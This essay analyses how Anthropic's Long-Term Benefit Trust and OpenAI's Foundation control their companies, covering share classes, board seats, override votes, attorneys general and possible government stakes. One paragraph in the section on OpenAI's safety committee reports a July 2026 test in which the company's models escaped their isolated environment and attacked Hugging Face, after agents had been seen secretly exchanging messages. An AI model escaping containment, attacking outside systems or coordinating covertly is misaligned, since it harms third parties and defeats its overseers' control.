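Mowshowitz believes the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and the designated seat shows how they might. The Trust chooses three directors freely and the founders choose three, so the designated director has the deciding vote when those groups disagree. As far as this account shows, the founders and employees cannot install their own candidate. But they can refuse candidates until the Trust proposes someone they accept, or keep an acceptable director whom the Trust wants to replace.

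Refusing every candidate might also suit the company's leaders. If the chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept his tie-breaking vote after the company listed, a vacancy in the designated seat would favour him over the Trust.

Employees could support either side. They know more about the company's models than most trustees do, and some may have joined because of its safety mission. But they also work for the managers whom the Trust is supposed to check, and any who own stock or options have money at stake, unlike the trustees. Their votes would depend a lot on whether managers could find out how each person had voted.

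凤凰网 compares the arrangement to the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI and suggests that Anthropic has turned this kind of employee power into a formal rule. The formal vote is much narrower, since it covers only one board seat. Anthropic's employees can still threaten to leave over anything else the trustees do, as OpenAI's employees did.

### How the Trust could end now

Stockholders appear to have kept a form of the override they had in 2023. According to 凤凰网, the Trust lasts until 85% of ordinary stockholders vote to end it, or until the Trust decides to withdraw with the board's approval. The 85% figure matches the higher threshold for the old combined vote. The old route of three separate votes is very unlikely to have survived unchanged, because it counted preferred stock and the listed company's filing sets out five classes of common stock.

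The same account mentions the 85% vote when it describes what happens after the founders' control ends. It does not settle whether stockholders could hold such a vote earlier or, if they could, whether the founders' share would count. The difference is large:

| Rule while the founders' share exists | Votes needed to end the Trust |
|---|---|
| The founders' share counts | The founders and about 70% of Class A votes |
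| Only Class A shares count | 85% of Class A votes, including any that the founders own |
| No vote until the founders' share ends | None possible |

In the first case, the founders would have a veto, because everyone else has only 49.9% of the vote. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points on top of their own 50.1%, or about 70% of the Class A votes. In the second case, their special share would not count, and they could vote only the ordinary shares they had kept.

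The founders would also gain the most from ending the Trust while their share was in force, because the share lets them vote on every director the Trust does not elect. If the Trust's four seats were filled by the general vote instead, the founders would choose the entire board.

The charter, the Trust Agreement and the related contracts contain the definitive wording. loops had thought Anthropic might publish the Trust Agreement and the Voting Agreement as part of the listing. Whatever Anthropic filed with its final prospectus takes precedence over press summaries and the 2023 and 2024 accounts.

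Most of Anthropic's largest business partners would not take part in an 85% vote of this kind. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no general votes. Zinner reports that Google also bought about $10 billion of stock around the time of the listing, but any Class N shares in that purchase would not have increased Google's influence over the Trust. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, which owns the block of 846.8 million shares, also holds Class N.

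Class N shares generally become Class A when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A large sale by Amazon could therefore create many new votes and reduce the weight of every existing Class A share.

Fried and Reiter's case for the override is weaker in a listed company. Trustees will fear removal only if someone could plausibly gather the votes. Small investors often do not vote, and if the new rule counts all outstanding votes, as the old one did, holders of just over 15% of them could block a removal by not voting. The founders might still make the threat credible, but only if their shares are counted in the vote.

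Withdrawal with the board's approval can end the Trust without a stockholder vote. The 2023 design let trustees and directors make changes together only until the Trust could elect most of the board. The new rule seems to let them end the Trust after that point, when the trustees have chosen four of the seven directors who must approve. Unless the agreement contains further safeguards, trustees under outside influence could abolish the Trust with the help of directors they chose.

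### When the founders or the Trust lose their share

The Class F share ends automatically if too few founders remain. 凤凰网 reports that the founders can also choose to give up their control ten years after the listing, which would be in late 2036. The September draft that Ya Libnan describes counted the founders "or their successors" and provided for a transition period. If the final charter also counts successors, the share could remain in force after the founders are gone.

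The Class T share has no expiry date, so the founders' share may well end first. The resulting control of the board would be roughly as follows, assuming that it keeps seven seats:

| Special shares in force | The Trust's four seats | The other three seats |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' share and Trust's share | The Trust, with possible employee votes on one seat | The founders |
| Trust's share only | The Trust | Class A holders |
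| Founders' share only | The founders, if these seats pass to the general vote | The founders |
| Neither | Class A holders | Class A holders |

Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trustees would elect four directors, and Class A holders would have to organise to elect three. The employees' vote on the designated seat might still restrain the Trust, if that vote outlasts the founders' share. The 85% override might also restrain it, but only in a conflict serious enough to unite almost all stockholders.

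Board elections also slow down when the founders' share ends, because staggered three-year terms then begin. If the Class A holders' seats were spread evenly among the three groups of directors, those holders would elect one director a year and need three annual meetings to replace all three. Removing directors sooner would also be hard, because Delaware law generally lets stockholders remove directors with staggered terms only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

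If the Trust's share ended as well, Class A holders would control the company as ordinary shareholders do. Anthropic would still be a public benefit corporation, but no separate body would choose directors to serve its public benefit purpose. With seven seats elected in groups of two or three, a buyer with most of the Class A votes could gain a board majority in two annual elections.

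## How OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company

Anthropic splits power over who sits on its board among trustees, founders, employees and stockholders. OpenAI concentrates nearly all of that power in the OpenAI Foundation, and stockholders of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, have no known way to vote the Foundation's rights away. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, which they are supposed to oversee.

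The arrangement dates from 28 October 2025. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The 2025 recapitalisation replaced the old ownership interests with ordinary shares, removed the cap and made the subsidiary a public benefit corporation.

### The Foundation's stake and its special shares

When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Based on the value of the Foundation's stake, the whole company was worth about $500 billion, so it would have to be worth around $5 trillion before the Foundation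 could receive those shares, or more if the company issues many new shares in the meantime.

The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, which nobody else holds. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but those have hardly any votes. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit, the Foundation's board has sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds these shares. The board can also remove directors, and it alone decides whether to give the shares up.

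The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It needs the same approval to amend its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

OpenAI also needs the Foundation's approval to issue new shares that vote on the election of directors, except for Class B shares issued in an acquisition or similar deal. That exception would be unnecessary if Class B shares had no say over directors, so they presumably carry the vote to remove directors, and perhaps a vote to elect them if the Foundation ever gives up its Class N shares. Read literally, the clause requires the Foundation's approval when OpenAI sells new Class B shares for cash, but not when it uses them to buy another company.

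### Who else can remove directors

The memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and legal advocates who opposed the restructuring, explains the difference by citing the company's charter. Under the charter, stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

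The Foundation can use its ordinary shares to resist such a vote. If the two-thirds rule counts all outstanding shares, the other shareholders, who owned 74% at the recapitalisation, would have needed about 90% of their shares to be voted in favour. They could not have succeeded without Microsoft, because the rest held only 47%. The Foundation's share has probably fallen since then. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, about 23% of the $852 billion at which investors had valued the company in June. With 23%, the Foundation would need allies holding a little more than 10% to block a two-thirds vote.

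If stockholders voted to dismiss a director, the Foundation would choose the successor, and the memorandum does not prevent it from appointing someone with the same views. OpenAI Group appears to have nine directors, so stockholders could dismiss three of them in a year, but the Foundation would fill all three seats.

*Not For Private Gain* nevertheless raises the concern that stockholders could use this power against directors they consider too committed to the mission. The concern is reasonable, because the threat of removal can influence directors just as the override can influence Anthropic's trustees. But investors could use the vote only to pressure individual directors, not to take over the board.

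Changing the Foundation's rights is harder still. The board would have to propose the amendment, and the Foundation can replace the whole board at any time. The Foundation would also have to approve the amendment in writing. The published conditions include no equivalent of the 85% vote that can end Anthropic's Trust. Stockholders who object to how the Foundation uses its powers can only try to persuade it, sue, or apply outside pressure.

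### Two boards with mostly the same members

In *Our structure*, OpenAI lists eight Foundation directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Seven of them also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI said it wanted the overlap to avoid fragmented governance and keep the mission and commercial success advancing together. Two more people joined both boards in July 2026.

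In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Trust, to its own board but not the company's. He too is a non-voting observer at the company. If nobody has left, the Foundation now has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition that, within a year of the recapitalisation, at least two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board. California's wording requires one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board, which, read strictly, means someone who was already a director in October 2025. That may just be loose drafting, and a newcomer who has never sat on the company's board is probably more independent than a director who has just left it.

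Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body that evaluates advanced models. The Foundation says he will recuse himself at the center from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The recusal protects the government's work from his interest in OpenAI more clearly than it protects the Foundation from government influence. A person with a federal role therefore helps choose OpenAI's entire board, an arrangement that does not require the government to own any OpenAI shares.

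The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's control in a way that voting rules can't fix. Directors who sit on both owe their duties to the mission when they meet as the Foundation, but must also consider stockholders' returns on most matters when they meet as the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, as saying that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The attorneys general require annual training on these duties. This helps directors who forget which role they are in, but does little for those who have come to see the company's success as the mission.

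The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The company's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

### What the safety committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee gives the Foundation a way to block a decision without replacing anyone. The committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The charter also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty to balance the two.

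Management still makes the first decision. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal advisory group assesses each model, and Altman or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe to release. If the committee disagrees, it has to step in, so it needs to learn of the decision in time. Kolter is entitled to all the information that the company's directors regularly receive, and to any other information they receive on safety and security.

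In court in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had held up other models, and that management had not pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the power works. It also counters a claim by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, or for how long, so the money at stake is hard to estimate. There is also no public example of what happens when management refuses a request.

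The limits of the committee's authority are also unclear. Its approval right applies to "safety and security", but OpenAI has published neither the contract behind it nor the 2024 board resolution that lists the committee's powers. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If the company treats military sales as ordinary business, the Foundation could stop a sale only by persuading or replacing directors.

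The committee consists of part-time directors. By September 2026 the Foundation had recruited people to make grants, but there was no public sign that it had hired anyone to help with oversight or appointed a chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". That description leaves out the Foundation's most important job, because the conditions make its committee responsible for overseeing the company's safety work.

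The committee's remit includes the development of models as well as their release, but it is not known whether anyone told it about the warning signs before an incident in July 2026. During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As early as May, staff had noticed supposedly separate agents exchanging messages. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. It later said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

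### What the attorneys general can enforce

Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in that state. Both offices could therefore have challenged the recapitalisation in court. They agreed not to object in return for about 20 commitments, including the Foundation's power over appointments, the safety committee's powers and the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety issues.

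Some of the commitments give the two offices a continuing role. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet them twice a year, and senior executives must be available every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own Class N rights. California also requires notice of any plan to move either headquarters out of the state. Its attorney general can hire experts to review these transactions at the Foundation's expense.

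Notice gives the attorneys general three weeks to study a deal and, if they object, go to court, but it does not let them veto the deal. Disputes under the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* points out that both offices' decisions not to object depend on the conditions being met, and that both reserved the right to ask a court to intervene.

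The attorneys general can also act without relying on the agreement. Not For Private Gain explains that Foundation directors must use their powers in line with their duties to the mission, and that an attorney general could in principle intervene if they kept company directors who undermined it, or if the safety committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. A commercial motive would be difficult to prove unless the committee had recorded its reasoning, so these critics want the attorneys general to demand written records made at the time of each decision.

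The attorneys general of California and Delaware therefore had a role in OpenAI's governance before any government owned a share. They have no seats or votes, but they can question executives regularly, and the directors know that they can sue. Their oversight could help the Foundation in a dispute with the federal government, because they answer to voters in their own states. It would protect the Foundation much less if the government enforcing the Foundation's duties were also a large stockholder.

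The officials also have interests of their own. In the first commitment of the California agreement, OpenAI agrees to keep both headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' legal duties and the mission. The preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue. Humanity as a whole has no obvious interest in whether OpenAI's offices are in San Francisco or Seattle. The commitment does little harm to the mission, but it shows that an official negotiating for a charity's beneficiaries can also obtain something for the official's own state.

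### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive by simple majority, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, told him on a video call. Four days later the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article, takes this account from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who drew on more than 300 interviews.

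The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Verfassungsblog (2026) describes concerns about both integrity and safety, but an independent review attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to AI safety. Later testimony at least partly supports the review. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

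The board came under pressure from employees, Microsoft and investors, but nobody overruled it by a vote. Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable by offering to hire Altman and the staff who followed him. If they had gone, the nonprofit would have kept full legal control of a company with almost no staff. Not For Private Gain cites a Reuters report from the time that investors considered suing. Their legal position looked weak because the old structure put the mission ahead of their profits, but they could still refuse to provide more money, and OpenAI needed a lot of it.

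Even people who had complained about Altman wanted him back. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told the board about problems with his management, yet she was the first to sign the staff letter demanding his return. Sutskever also signed it, although he had announced the dismissal himself. Both may have preferred a badly run OpenAI to the company's collapse. Before dismissing a chief executive, a board needs to know whether enough of the staff will stay, and OpenAI's board evidently didn't know this.

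Dismissing Altman directly would now take more votes than before. The company's October 2025 bylaws require two-thirds of its nonemployee directors to agree, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which cites an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Elon Musk. With eight nonemployee directors, that means six votes.

The Foundation could get round this rule by replacing directors who refused to dismiss him. If its 11 directors decide by simple majority, that would also take six votes, but Kolter and Christiano could vote. Four of the directors who sit on both boards could therefore force the replacements if Kolter and Christiano joined them, while under the company's bylaws the same four would be two votes short of dismissing him.

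Under the 2025 deal, Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI can now look for other suppliers if Microsoft takes sides in a dispute, but its employees can still leave as easily as before.

### How OpenAI came to keep nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business and made the nonprofit a charity working in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit's board was in charge when OpenAI proposed this, and no investor or government had outvoted it, so the body meant to protect the mission was prepared to give up its main means of doing so.

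Not For Private Gain compared the plan with the structures before and after it:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None beyond a minority stockholder's | Appoints all directors; can stop releases on safety grounds |
| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No | On safety and security |
| Attorneys general's oversight of the business | Yes | No | Through the Foundation's powers and the agreed conditions |
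| Nonprofit's economic interest | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, plus the warrant |

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024 after news of OpenAI's planned conversion, and later hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the plan. Opposition grew the following spring. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that removing nonprofit control would violate the duty owed to the nonprofit's beneficiaries. Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 9 April 2025. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

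The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI describes nearly a year of constructive dialogue with both offices. Both agree that the officials mattered, though each has a reason to present the outcome as its own success. The petitioners' influence is harder to judge. Ten days after changing its plan, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

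Critics may have had more effect on the details. In a follow-up letter in May, Not For Private Gain warned that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter created one. The final charter created that duty for safety and security. The attorneys general may have reached the same conclusion on their own, but the change shows that the 5 May announcement had left important terms open.

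Keeping control with the nonprofit also protected the people who ran OpenAI. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover bid from Musk. *Not For Private Gain* cites that report and argues that, if most Foundation directors are loyal to the company first, their power mainly strengthens them against large stockholders such as Microsoft. A hostile government that bought shares would face the same defence.

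### Litigation and listing plans

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money early on, had sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks and ended in May 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed too late, and that the judge dismissed the case. The verdict removed a threat to OpenAI's structure but did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The trial was useful to outsiders mainly for its testimony, including Kolter's account of delayed models.

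OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock exchange listing in June 2026, but said a listing might "be a while" because some things were probably easier to do as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). By September, Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and the listing had slipped to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). On 1 December, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported a new target of the first half of 2027. OpenAI was then trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

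After a listing, the Foundation would keep its rights for as long as it held the Class N shares. But preparing to list will give OpenAI a reason to revise its share classes, and underwriters or large investors may ask for weaker special rights. The Foundation could refuse, but if it agreed to a material reduction, the attorneys general would get 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contract will both survive a listing. The contract needs separate confirmation because the committee's approval right depends on it.

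### A foundation with billions and trustees with nothing

The two trustee bodies differ in almost every respect that matters for control:

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it appoints | All | Four of seven, one of them subject to further approval |
| Overlap with the company's board | Nine of 11 members | None |
| Economic stake | 26% at the recapitalisation | None |
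| Direct power to stop a model's release | Yes, through its safety committee | No |
| Stockholder vote that can end its powers | None known | 85%, on terms that remain unclear |
| Outsiders who can enforce its duties | Two attorneys general | The company and long-standing stockholders |

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation has an economic stake that gives it a reason to protect the company's value. If its safety committee stopped a release and the company's value fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion on paper, 20 times the minimum it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. Its directors would not lose that money themselves, but they would have less to spend on curing diseases, one of the Foundation's main causes. A conscientious director could find that a stronger reason to release the model than personal gain.

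The warrant adds to the pressure, because it pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain says this could lead the Foundation to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. The effect on a typical safety decision is probably small, since no single release is likely to determine the share price in 2040. The warrant would matter more if the Foundation had to decide whether OpenAI should stop competing and help another developer, as it should in some circumstances under its published principles.

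Wealth can also make a trustee body more independent. The Foundation could sell shares to hire its own engineers, lawyers and auditors, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to ask the company they oversee for resources. The Foundation's ordinary shares also make it harder for other investors to dismiss directors. OpenAI has not settled whether the shares it has offered the US government would come out of the Foundation's holding. If they did, this advantage would shrink. So far the Foundation has used its money for grants and has shown no sign of building an independent oversight staff.

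A rich foundation is also a more attractive takeover target than a trust with no assets. Whoever gained a lasting majority on the OpenAI Foundation's board would choose all of OpenAI's directors and control assets worth nearly $200 billion. The Foundation has no stockholders to elect a different board, so its directors presumably choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. If a government won over six of the Foundation's 11 directors, OpenAI's stockholders could dismiss three company directors a year but could not appoint their replacements. The attorneys general would be the only outsiders with clear authority to challenge the Foundation's directors in court.

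## How a state could become a major shareholder

How a state acquires shares largely determines what power comes with them. A government that buys stock on an exchange gets only the votes the share class already carries. A government that offers subsidies, permits or a rescue in exchange for shares can negotiate for board seats and vetoes, or agree to go without them. A legislature can also override the charter altogether.

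### Buying shares

A government, like anyone else, can buy Anthropic's Class A shares on the Nasdaq. These shares carry votes, but no board seat and no veto. The main obstacle is price. If the company is worth $1 trillion, a 10% stake costs $100 billion, more than the record sum Anthropic raised in its listing. The US government would need Congress to provide the money, and a foreign government could face a national security review.

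OpenAI's shares are not listed, so a state would have to buy them from an existing holder or the company. If OpenAI sold the state new shares with the right to vote in director elections, the Foundation would have to approve the sale.

Some states already own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic through sovereign wealth funds and similar state investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority bought Anthropic stock in September 2025. GIC and MGX were among the lead investors in Anthropic's next round, in February 2026.

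The companies named these investors but did not say how many votes each received. At Anthropic, the number depends on the share class. None of these funds is known to have a board seat or veto at either company.

The United States has no national fund of this kind. President Trump called for one in an executive order in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that an executive order cannot create one. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that DeHaven also distinguishes a fund of AI shares from those of Norway and Alaska, which invest revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

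### Shares in exchange for money or permission

In August 2025 the US government converted grants it had promised to the chipmaker Intel into a 9.9% stake, at $20.47 a share, according to Tom's Hardware. The grants came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor factories.

Intel announced that the government would be a passive owner, with no board seat and no special rights to information. The government holds about a tenth of the votes, but it agreed to vote with Intel's board on matters that need stockholders' approval, with limited exceptions. It can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51%. This makes selling that business more costly for the other stockholders, because the government could buy cheap shares and dilute theirs, but it doesn't give the government a veto.

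At an AI developer, a similar promise to vote as the board recommends would strengthen whoever controls the board. At Anthropic, a state that made this promise and held 10% of the Class A shares would normally follow the recommendations of a board on which the Trust had elected the majority. The state's votes would help protect the trustees from other stockholders, but only while the promise lasted and the trustees kept their influence over the board.

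US Steel is close to the opposite case. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought it in June 2025, the US government made a golden share one condition of its approval. This single share gives the government no meaningful part of US Steel's profits, but lets it appoint an independent director and veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, transferring production or jobs abroad, and cutting promised investment. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) also mentions a government veto over plant closures.

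A veto normally lets its holder stop a plan but not impose one. The veto over cuts to US Steel's promised investment goes further, because the government can use it to hold the company to that spending. A golden share in an AI developer could work the same way. If the company had promised to reserve computing capacity for the military, for instance, the share could prevent its directors from withdrawing that capacity on safety grounds without the government's consent.

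In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but reportedly reversed the decision after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned that the government would use its veto. While Trump is president, the consent rights belong to him or someone he designates; under later presidents they pass to government departments. The charter names a particular politician, which makes this arrangement nearly the opposite of an independent trustee body.

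*An End to AI Competition?*, an analysis by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, describes the golden share as the first of a series of deals. According to another article by the think tank, the government has since taken stakes by using the CHIPS Act and the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, and by converting loans into shares. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum computing companies $2.013 billion in grants in return for shares. One of them, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, reportedly planned to hand over about 1% of its stock.

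A state is less likely to get shares in exchange for subsidies from Anthropic or OpenAI than from a struggling manufacturer, because both have raised tens of billions of dollars privately. They depend more on government permits and contracts. The Intel and US Steel deals show how much the terms can vary even under one administration, so the size of a state's stake is a poor guide to its power on its own.

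### Rescue

A company that needs rescuing has much less room to bargain. When the US Treasury rescued General Motors in 2009, it ended up with about 61% of the new company. The Treasury said it would vote only on core matters, such as electing directors. But months before it owned any of the stock, it was able to force out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, because General Motors needed its loans to survive.

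A government that rescued an AI developer could make its money conditional on a change to the trustee body. At OpenAI, the Foundation could agree to give up its Class N shares. At Anthropic, the Trust could apparently withdraw with the board's approval. Trustees who refused might cause the company to collapse, and if the government promised to continue the company's safety work, they would find little guidance in their duty to the mission.

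Neither company is close to needing a rescue, though OpenAI's difficulty in raising as much as it wanted in late 2026 shows how much it still depends on outside money. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, the June 2026 report that first revealed talks about federal stakes in AI companies, warns that already holding shares could give the government more reason to bail them out.

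### Trump's remarks and OpenAI's 5%

The talks NOTUS revealed were about companies voluntarily giving shares to the government. Sam Altman had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025 and had since raised it again with senior officials. Trump confirmed the talks to reporters on 5 June 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, quotes him as describing an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". Trump expected to meet the large AI developers at the White House the following week.

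Trump spoke about money and public opinion, saying that people would like AI better if they benefited from its success. He gave no figure for the government's stake and did not mention voting rights. Industry supporters of the idea had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

OpenAI had published its own version in April, in the policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. It proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven economic growth. Policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to provide its initial funding, and the fund could invest in AI developers and the many other companies that use the technology. In the passage NOTUS quotes, OpenAI describes how the fund would share wealth but not who would vote its shares.

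On 2 July the Financial Times reported a more specific idea, a 5% stake in OpenAI for the US government. The stake was worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's valuation then of $852 billion, and would be worth over $60 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and says the goal was for other AI developers to hand over similar stakes.

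Who bears the cost would depend on where the shares came from. If OpenAI issued new shares, every existing owner would be diluted. If the Foundation gave up five percentage points of its roughly 23% stake, it would lose more than a fifth of its holding. As a charity, it would also have to justify giving tens of billions of dollars to a government. According to NOTUS, people familiar with the talks were unsure what legal mechanism a company could use to transfer the shares.

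Where the shares are held would affect who votes. Lutnick favoured a national wealth fund, according to Fortune (2026), while the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts that a 2025 law created for children. A national fund would give a few officials one large block of votes. With Trump Accounts, the votes might go to fund managers or be spread among millions of families, or the shares might carry no votes. The public could receive the same income in each case, but only the national fund would make the government a powerful shareholder.

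Officials had not decided what to do with the income either. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI Companies* (2026) notes that the earnings could go to the Treasury, where Congress would decide how to spend them, or to a separate fund, which parties might fight to control. Income from the government's existing shareholdings has no set purpose, according to Fortune (2026).

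OpenAI may have made the offer for reasons besides generosity. Tom's Hardware points out that news of it came days after Washington delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6 model. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that Altman might want to win over the public, befriend Trump or secure government contracts. Any of these motives would favour a stake that gives the government a financial interest in the company's success but leaves the company in charge, much like the government's stake in Intel.

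A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing a stake with the administration in June, and by July Anthropic, Google and Meta had not said they would join OpenAI's plan. Anthropic has nevertheless suggested national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI as a possible economic policy. It saw a role for such a fund beyond payments, saying in a passage quoted in Sanders's bill that the fund could "shape the sector's behavior".

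### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, proposed compulsory share transfers in early June and introduced a bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June. The bill would impose a tax, payable only in new shares, on companies whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. The tax would give the government half of each company, so a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more. The company would owe the government further shares each time it issued stock, including to employees, so the government's half could not be diluted.

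The government's stake could grow beyond half. A company that underpaid the tax would owe a penalty that brings the total to 60%. The stake would also rise if the company bought back shares from its other owners. If the government and private owners each held 100 shares and the company bought back ten private shares, the government would own 52.6%.

The clause that matters most to trustee bodies requires the new shares to match the existing ones class by class, whatever the charter says about issuing them. The tax covers all "stock", with no exception for shares that have no economic value. Read literally, the bill would give the government a second Class T share at Anthropic, equal to the Trust's, and a second founders' share. At OpenAI, it would give the government as many Class N shares as the Foundation holds. Holding half of such a class would probably let the government block the trustees'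 choice of directors, but not impose its own. No other route discussed here gives a state shares in the trustees' own class without their consent.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote all these shares and would have to use them to elect as many directors as possible. In an earlier newspaper article, Sanders had promised the government equal representation on each company's board, according to The Washington Times (2026), but the bill does not fix the number of seats. The number the commission could fill would depend on each company's charter.

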